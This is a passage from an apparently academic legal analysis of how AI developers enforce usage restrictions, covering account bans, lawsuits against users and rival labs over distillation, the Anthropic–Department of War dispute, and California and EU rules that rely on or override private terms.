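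Police had arrested Harwood in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors, five months before xAI sued. He could go to prison if convicted, whereas in xAI's suit he could lose only money and access to Grok. Any damages would go to xAI, not to the people in the pictures. xAI may also have had a motive other than deterrence, since it was defending claims in London and Baltimore that blamed it for Grok's sexual images, and in its complaint against Harwood it emphasises that he got round Grok's refusals. Harwood had not publicly responded to the suit when The Next Web reported it.

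### Closing accounts

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It had banned 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, according to an earlier edition of the same page (Anthropic 2026), and 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic 2025). In the Harwood complaint, xAI said it had suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent over 73,000 reports to the US centre that collects reports of child abuse material. It said these reports had led to nearly 250 arrests in 2026.

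These totals are a poor measure of harmful use. Anthropic counts bans for breaching any of its terms, including its rule on which countries may use Claude, and does not break the figure down. Some of the increase probably comes from networks of fake accounts, since one operator can open thousands of them. Other companies mostly publish case studies. OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Its report of June 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of banned accounts that probably originated in China, but does not give the number of accounts. Google's and Microsoft's threat reports also tend to describe particular campaigns.

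Developers have good reason to prefer suspension to lawsuits. It is quick and needs no court, so it avoids most of the legal obstacles that Henderson and Lemley describe.

That speed also makes mistakes likely, and the company that imposed the ban hears the appeal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. In late 2024 the proportion was about 4%. We cannot use these figures to estimate what share of all bans were wrong, because most banned users never appealed, and those who did may have had better cases.

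A banned user can also come back. In June 2025, OpenAI closed the account of a user whose conversations its automated systems had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the company considered telling the police but did not. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI found her second account only after police released her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police (Michigan Public 2026), and several victims' families have sued the company.

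We don't know whether a police report would have prevented the shooting. But closing the account only removed one tool and did not change the danger to other people. Police can question someone or search a house, whereas a developer can only withdraw its own service. Withdrawal has a limited effect if the user has alternatives. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that people who misuse its models may use other companies' models at different stages of the same operation.

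A suspension also cannot undo what someone has already built. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a subscriber, apparently a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service, who used Claude to develop a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account. According to Anthropic, it also bypassed a legal requirement for a court order. Public law had not restrained the surveillance either, as Stallman would have predicted for a state that breaks its own rules.

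People protected by a use restriction usually cannot demand that the provider suspend a user who breaks it. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had fuelled the delusions of an ex-partner who was stalking her. She asked a San Francisco court to make the company block him and preserve its records (Hoodline, 2026). According to The Decoder, OpenAI told reporters that it had identified and blocked the relevant accounts, which gave her at least part of what she wanted, though she had no contractual right to it.

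Suspension may have more effect on large customers, who cannot change suppliers as easily. In August 2025, *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and in September the company withdrew some storage and AI services from the unit. Microsoft had not looked at the unit's data, and it acknowledged that the newspaper's reporting had prompted its review. But *The Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military.

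### Misuse of open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot stop someone from using them by closing an account. In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that turned ordinary photographs into nude pictures and had received about 200 million visits in six months. Henderson and Lemley cite the complaint, *People v. Sol Ecom*, which describes how people had modified open models to make such images.

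The City Attorney relied on California's unfair competition law, which lets public lawyers seek penalties and injunctions against businesses that break other laws. He did not need a contract with the operators, a copyright in the weights or a financial loss. In 2025 one operator agreed to pay $100,000 and stop running such sites, and by then ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. The success was partial because new sites can open under other names or in other countries, but no developer of the underlying models is known to have achieved anything similar by enforcing its licence.

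Victims have started to sue developers instead. In July 2026, plaintiffs who were already suing xAI over sexual images of children added Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. They allege that the app used to make images of three teenagers relied on Stability AI's tools (Michigan Public 2026). Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says the company released its models without adequate safeguards. The plaintiffs are not trying to enforce the licence. A licence term banning such images would probably be a weak defence, because it does not make the model harder to misuse.

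A developer may be able to do little about a breach even when it knows of one, as Meta's experience with Llama shows. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had published a paper describing how they adapted an early version of Llama into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's policy banned military use, and the company called the use unauthorised, but it could not take the weights back and is not known to have sued anyone.

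A few days later, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The ban had not stopped the Chinese researchers, and Meta then waived it for customers it approved of. Governments can also pressure a developer to grant such a waiver, as the US Department of War did with Anthropic.

### Copying by rival laboratories

The largest recorded breaches of model terms involve distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fake accounts to copy Claude in violation of its terms, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

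Closing accounts did not end the copying. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributed 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

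These are Anthropic's own counts, and it has a commercial interest in the dispute. It had earlier told US senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). The campaign may have grown sharply in July, or Anthropic may later have linked more traffic to Alibaba. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and said distillation is a common practice that US companies also use (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Distillation is common, but that has no bearing on whether Alibaba used fake accounts.

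None of the American developers is known to have sued a Chinese laboratory over this. Legal analysts cited by TechInformed consider the remedies limited because the restrictions rest on contract, not copyright. Copyright law might also displace the contract claim, and an American company would have trouble collecting damages in China.

The developers have turned to one another and to the government instead. OpenAI sent a memorandum to a congressional committee on China in February. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through an industry body to detect copying, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In September, several US agencies issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese firms. But as of mid-October, the government had not put any of the accused companies on its export blacklist over distillation,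 and the executive branch had not adopted a comprehensive policy on the practice (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

A US rule introduced in November restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays at Chinese laboratories to this rule and to technical blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

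The chip rule does not enforce anyone's terms of service, and a company that had never copied Claude could lose access to chips under it. The US government also has its own reason to care about copying, because copying could weaken its chip controls by letting Chinese developers draw on American models' abilities (Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* 2026). Developers cannot expect the same government help with every ban in their policies.

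### Terms as a defence

Developers also use their terms to defend themselves against lawsuits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In November, OpenAI argued that he had broken its terms, which barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied that he had used the product as OpenAI had designed it to work.

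No court seems to have ruled yet on the argument about the terms. It looks vulnerable, because California generally lets minors disown their contracts and the parents are also suing for their own loss. OpenAI may still be able to argue that a user's conduct contributed to the harm, but that argument rests on general negligence law and does not depend on a contract.

Courts have already had to rule on terms that say where a user may sue. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexual images that Grok had made of her at other users' request. xAI then sued her in Texas for $75,000, claiming that its terms required her to bring disputes there (KEYT). She argued that the terms did not apply because her claim concerned images other people had made, not her own use of the platform (Fortune, 2026). Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of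 Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that xAI was still asking the Texas court in August to let its case proceed. xAI sued Harwood for allegedly making images of this kind six months after it sued St. Clair.

xAI made a similar argument in a proposed class action in San José, where four people are suing over sexual images made with Grok. It wanted to move the case to Texas because, it said, three of them had clicked "Got it" on notices about new terms for X, the social network that carries Grok. The fourth is not alleged to use X at all. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that three judges in the same district had enforced X's Texas clause, while the law professor Eric Goldman called courts "inconsistent" on whether users are bound by updated terms.

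In August 2026 another federal judge in California refused to send a Grok user's privacy suit to Texas because, the judge found, Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. xAI could face the same objection when it sues a user, since a user who is not bound by the clause about Texas for lack of notice is probably not bound by the ban on intimate images either.

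### Who noticed and who acted

The table compares the main cases. "Private terms" means that the developer relied on its contract or policy and did not go to court.

| Case | Who noticed | Who acted | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen access to Azure OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft | Hacking, copyright, trademark and racketeering statutes, and torts | Website seized and defendants named |
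| Harwood's alleged use of Grok | Not clear from public reports | Police, then xAI | Criminal law, then contract | Arrest, followed by a civil suit |
| Tumbler Ridge account | OpenAI | OpenAI | Private terms | Account closed, but a second one went unnoticed |
| Surveillance system in Mali | Anthropic | Anthropic | Private terms | Account closed, but the system kept running |
| Israeli military unit | Journalists | Microsoft | Private terms | Some services withdrawn |
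| Nudification websites | City lawyers, after press coverage | San Francisco City Attorney | Unfair competition law | One settlement, and ten sites closed or blocked in California |
| Chinese military research with Llama | Journalists | Nobody, beyond Meta's objection | None used | No known effect on the researchers |
| Alleged copying by Alibaba | Anthropic | Anthropic, then US agencies | Private terms, then an official advisory | Accounts closed, but copying resumed |

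Developers noticed breaches themselves mainly when the model ran on their own or a partner's computers, and even then they sometimes needed outside help. For example, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) explains that OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp. In these cases, offenders lost access under the private terms, while the arrest and the financial penalty came from public law.

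These cases don't fairly represent how well bans work. Anthropic says it chose the cases in its September report because they were notable and new, and journalists are more likely to write about deaths, armies and celebrities than about ordinary users. The public record also misses people who give up once a developer closes their account and people who misuse a model at home.

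## Case study: Anthropic's contract limits and the US Department of War

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two bans on military use, and Anthropic refused. The dispute that followed is the most public test so far of whether a private limit can survive pressure from a powerful customer. Anthropic and OpenAI could lose most of the users whose accounts they closed without much harm to themselves, but the department was able to retaliate.

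### Two bans that Anthropic could not police

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

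Anthropic had already relaxed its usual policy for the Department of War, which could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But the policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In lethal autonomous warfare, a system such as Claude would identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for an attack and launch a weapon, without a person making the decision.

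Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it. This put Anthropic closer to the position of a company that publishes its weights. It would probably have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. It could still withhold the next model, which the Department would eventually want.

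The bans also reached the Department partly through other companies. The companies whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to the usage policy, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, referred to the terms of its contract with the Department's prime contractor.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Before the dispute became public, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

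On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. Kessler had complained that large firms impose their forms on weaker customers. Here the customer wrote the form, and every AI supplier had to accept it or lose the business.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two bans. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The first reason is a supplier's judgement about its own product, and it might not apply to a better model. The second is an opinion about the law, which may be correct even though a software company has no special authority on legal questions.

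At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

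Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Department wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that no business dealing with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed a determination that Anthropic's products presented a supply chain risk. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

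Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, many times the maximum value of its agreement with the Department. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the dispute. A developer deciding whether to keep a ban has to consider these wider losses as well as the loss of the contract itself.

### Two statutes and two courts

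Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from 2010, lets the Secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive national security systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

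| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law | The exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion |
| Final ruling | Measures unlawful, 27 August | Exclusion lawful, by 2–1, 25 September |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
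| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 definition and that the government had punished it for criticising the administration. She relied partly on timing. The two bans had been in place for two years, during which Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance and consistent praise. Hegseth raised the idea of a supply chain risk only after the disagreement had reached the press. She also noted that the government was still discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, which it would be unlikely to do if it suspected the company of sabotage.

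Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 law. Restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the two bans covered an overseas military operation had also left the Department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

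The two courts described these events differently. Judge Lin discussed one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic helped fix the problem. On the military operation, an Anthropic executive had commented to a contractor, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection.

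Some claims about the technology that seem to conflict are compatible. Anthropic cannot change a deployed model, but the model may still refuse a task because of how Anthropic trained it. The Department tests each model before deployment, which should reveal many such refusals, though probably not every one that could occur in a war. If a developer bans a use only by contract, the ban is hard to enforce. Training the model to refuse that use removes the need for a court, but it gives the customer a reason to distrust the product.

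The disagreement over free speech matters more for use restrictions in general. Under the majority's reasoning, a company that argues publicly for legal limits on AI has a different claim from one that insists on limits in its own contract, and the Department may exclude the second company for refusing the term the Department wants. Judge Lin also accepted that the Department could choose another supplier, but she objected to penalties that went far beyond ending a contract.

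The government had gentler options. An article on the legal site Lawfare lists several, including terminating contracts, declining to renew them and telling prime contractors not to use Anthropic on particular projects. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

After the early rulings, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could not take part in Department contracts but could still work for other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude except in their work for the Department. After the September decision, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

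On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

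### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that none of the Department's many other vendors had raised the same concerns. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI published part of its agreement with the Department. The Department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI said the two sides had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards. Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum quoted by Judge Lin, but he was criticising a competitor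 that had just won the business his company had lost.

The clause on weapons depends on what other rules already require. The Department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The Department can rewrite this policy, so a contract that simply follows it restricts the Department only as long as the Department wishes.

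Surveillance law also leaves gaps. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought commercial location data from phones, including phones in the United States, and did not think it needed a warrant. A model could combine many such records into profiles of people who are not suspected of anything. A promise to stay within the law would not prevent this if the purchase and the analysis were both lawful. OpenAI's added sentence might prevent it, but it is unclear whether the sentence's phrase "consistent with applicable laws" narrows the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids. The FLUX licence's ban on intimate images is ambiguous in the same way.

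A promise to obey existing law may still give the supplier contractual grounds to object or leave when the customer breaks the law. It can also hold the customer to the law in force at signing, as OpenAI said its contract did, even if that law is later relaxed. Both effects depend on the supplier finding out what the customer has done and being willing to risk losing the customer.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that was true, Anthropic's bans would have prevented little that the Department was planning at the time, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to decide which uses were allowed.

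### Whether a supplier should set military limits

The government's supporters argue that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces fight, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

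Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. No military could easily accept this in combat. Judge Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

Amodei agreed that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. On his account, Anthropic was declining to supply a product for two uses, which is different from telling the armed forces what to do. The Department could still pursue either use with another company's model or one of its own. The case for a supplier's refusal is strongest where no legislation covers the use, because dropping the contractual ban then leaves the decision to the executive alone. The "any lawful use" term came from a memorandum by an appointed official, and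 Congress did not vote on it.

Both sides accept that Anthropic may refuse to sell and that the Department may refuse to buy. They disagree about whether a supplier may keep its limits while continuing to sell to the Department. The government has the better argument about who should decide, because its officials answer, however imperfectly, to Congress and the public. That argument supports choosing a different supplier, but it is a much weaker justification for telling every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic.

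### Procurement as a way of making rules

Governments have long made policy through what they buy. Christopher McCrudden's *Buying Social Justice* (2007) describes how they have used public contracts to promote equality. In the United States, for example, a 1965 executive order banned federal contractors from discriminating in employment. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 without a vote in Congress. Governments can make rules quickly through procurement, but a new administration can remove them just as quickly.

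*Procurement as Policy* (Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, 2019) argues that agencies buying machine-learning systems often adopt the policy choices built into them without the public process a regulation would require. It recommends that agencies treat these choices as policy and seek expert advice and public participation. The criticism applies to both Anthropic and the Department, because Amodei and Michael used private email to exchange drafts about surveillance of Americans, and the public first learned of the disagreement through unnamed sources in the press.

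Legislation would set these limits publicly. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would restrict the Department's use of AI to kill without human authorisation and to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. If enacted, it would apply regardless of which company supplied the model, and a contract could not override it.

Secrecy would also make a statute hard to enforce. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their communications. But congressional committees and inspectors general have ways to obtain classified records, whereas Anthropic could not read the Department's prompts.

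### No claim for breach

Both suits concerned what the government did after Anthropic refused to change its terms. Anthropic did not ask either court to enforce its bans, and it did not allege that the Department had used Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous warfare. The rulings therefore leave open whether a court would order the Department to obey such a ban, and what Anthropic could recover for a breach. If the Department had watched an American in breach of the policy, that person would have faced the same difficulties in enforcing it as the woman in the faked picture.

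Anthropic kept its two bans under heavy pressure, so a private limit can last longer than a sceptic might expect. But even a complete court victory would have protected people only from misuse of Claude. Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March left the Department free to switch to other AI suppliers, and at least one rival was ready to sign within hours.

A developer may have more bargaining power when the customer cannot easily replace its model. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun deploying Mythos in April while the Department was defending the exclusion in court, according to news reports cited by Judge Lin. The reports did not establish what terms the agency had accepted.

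## Statutes and regulators that rely on, require or override private restrictions

The Department of War wanted Anthropic's limits removed, but other public bodies have tried to make use of private restrictions. A law can require developers to include a term in their contracts, make a legal duty depend on such a term, or punish a company that misdescribes its own rules. It can also stop a company from relying on a term.

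### A required term that lasted 59 days

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires companies that make image, video or sound generators to embed a hidden, machine-readable mark in whatever their systems produce. The mark records the company, the system, the date and a unique number. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the original Act obliged a provider that licensed its system to "require by contract" that the licensee keep the marking feature. A provider that learned that a licensee had disabled the feature had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

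Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, and that the legislature postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026. On 30 September the governor signed an amendment, SB 1000, which took effect at once and removed the compulsory term and the compulsory revocation, so California required the term for 59 days.

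Under the new text, published by CalMatters (2026), the provider only has to tell licensees about their duties under the Act. If the provider later knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end that licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and must report which it did. If the licensee does neither or fails to report, the provider has to inform the state's Attorney General. The provider has no duty to look for breaches.

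Software companies had lobbied for a change of this kind. In June, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs objected that users of open-source licences, which are perpetual and irrevocable, could not accept a law that forced developers to revoke them. They proposed notices instead. Black Forest Labs' participation was odd because its licence for FLUX.2 Dev ends automatically on any breach, though it has released other models under the Apache licence.

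Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy disagreed in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (2026). He pointed out that the MIT licence lets distributors add their own terms, and that the GNU General Public License (GPL) already ends when someone violates it. If a distributor cannot obey both the GPL and another legal duty, the GPL requires it to stop distributing. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) found his analysis persuasive. Kühn seems to be right that open-source licences can accommodate termination, but the legislature still gave providers the option to send a notice.

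### Revoking a licence for downloaded weights

If a licensee has downloaded the weights, revoking the licence in practice means sending an email. Revocation had more legal force under the original Act than under an ordinary licence, because the Act required the licensee to stop using the weights even if the provider had no copyright in them. The amended Act imposes much the same duty on a licensee who receives a notice, and anyone who violates the Act is liable for $5,000 per violation. Only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue to recover it.

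The difficulty is finding the licensee. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a commentary on an earlier draft, observes that someone with the weights can remove the marking step in an afternoon, and argues that a developer who publishes weights under a permissive licence has no licensees in the relevant sense. In the earlier chain of A, B and C, A could send B a notice if it knew who B was, but C, who found a copy without its licence, would never receive one.

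Two other rules depend less on licences. SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, so a hobbyist who modifies an image model and publishes it in California may himself have to comply as a provider. From January 2027, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the marks. Hugging Face can take down such a model whether or not the uploader accepted a licence. The commentary predicts that cautious platforms will filter uploads or demand written assurances instead of examining each model, which would also keep out harmless models.

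On the same day, the governor approved a ban on deleting digital watermarks and changes to the laws on likeness and impersonation that cover explicit deepfakes, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The Transparency Act helps the woman in the faked picture less directly. If the mark survives, she can identify the system that made the picture, but the checking tool generally may not reveal personal information, so she will not learn who used the system.

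### Ruling out high-risk uses in Europe

The EU's AI Act imposes heavy duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. If a company takes another developer's general-purpose chatbot and sells it as a tool for ranking job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the Act's *Article 25*. The chatbot's developer normally has to help that company comply by supplying documentation, explaining known faults and giving access for testing.

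The developer escapes this duty if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in a usage policy could be enough. The developer does not have to enforce the ban or show that anyone obeys it. The recruitment company still has to meet all of a provider's obligations, but without the developer's help. That company might choose a more willing supplier. If it carries on with the same system, job applicants will face a tool whose seller knows less about its faults.

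A contractual ban on high-risk uses can also affect whether the developer's own system counts as high-risk, which depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026. Smith's *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (2026) quotes a passage under which a system presented as "broadly applicable" counts as intended for high-risk uses unless its documents consistently exclude them. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a clause in the terms of service won't help if the company's marketing promotes those uses. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) adds that foreseeable misuse does not by itself become part of the intended purpose.

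Under this approach, the developer's sales material matters as much as its terms. DLA Piper (2026) thinks the standard may be hard for providers to meet, since many advertise general-purpose systems for recruitment and legal research. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June, and the first high-risk rules are due to apply from December 2027, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

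A developer's terms count for much less under the new European ban on faked intimate images. The European Parliament and Council require providers to have "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". A licence term might qualify as one of the other safeguards, but on this wording it cannot replace the technical measures.

### When a restricted licence counts as open source

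The AI Act also exempts providers from some duties if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and certain information about it. They need not write the usual technical documentation or supply it to companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, and every provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

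The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models are less strict than the Open Source Definition, which would exclude any licence that bans a field of use. In one paragraph, the Commission tells licensors not to restrict use beyond requiring attribution and distribution on comparable terms, but in a later one it allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

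The table applies these guidelines to terms discussed earlier. The Commission itself gives only the first two kinds as examples.

| Term | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Non-commercial use only, as in the FLUX licence | Rules it out |
| A separate licence for companies with very many users, as in Llama's terms | Rules it out |
| No intimate images of people who have not consented | Probably acceptable |
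| No use by 16 named organisations, as in Lerna's short-lived licence | Probably rules it out, as unfairly targeting particular users |
| No "lies or propaganda", as in the sample licence from Contractor and colleagues | Doubtful, because the criterion is hardly objective |

A developer that wants the exemption therefore has a reason to cut vague bans and bans on commercial use from its licence and keep the precise ones. It does not have to show that a court would enforce the bans it keeps. The guidelines describe open-source licensing as using copyright but do not address the possibility that nobody owns copyright in the weights.

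A geographic term can have a larger effect. If a developer clearly excludes distribution and use of its model in the EU, including as part of other products, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider instead of the developer. Meta's Llama 4 terms withhold rights in its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people and companies based in the EU, but let them use products that contain those models. That exclusion is probably too narrow to shift the provider's duties away from Meta.

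### Holding companies to their published rules

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about something likely to affect their decisions. In September 2025 the FTC and the state of Utah accused Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, of claiming to have strict rules against child abuse material and non-consensual videos while doing little to block either. Aylo settled, paying Utah $5 million and agreeing to set up a programme to keep such material off its sites.

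An AI developer could face a similar claim if it said it screened every picture for intimate content and did not. A company that only bans a use is harder to challenge, because it has not said how often it catches violations. Henderson and Lemley found that models would answer requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though their developers' terms forbade such uses, but a reader of those terms might not have expected the models to refuse.

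Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that publishes nothing about enforcement has made few statements that could turn out to be false. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, and individuals cannot sue under the federal statute. Someone who has never used an image generator would struggle to show that its published rules misled her.

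Regulators may want to enforce a developer's terms against other companies. Henderson and Lemley note that Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, said DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on AI outputs in breach of OpenAI's policies. If the FTC adopted that view, breaking a private ban on distillation could also violate public law, even where copyright law might displace the contract claim. But she was speaking for herself, and the FTC is not known to have brought such a case.

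The EU's Digital Services Act regulates more directly how online services apply their terms. Article 14 requires intermediary services to explain their restrictions on users' content in clear language and tell users about significant changes. They must also apply those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to everyone's rights and legitimate interests. A service that breaches these duties can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

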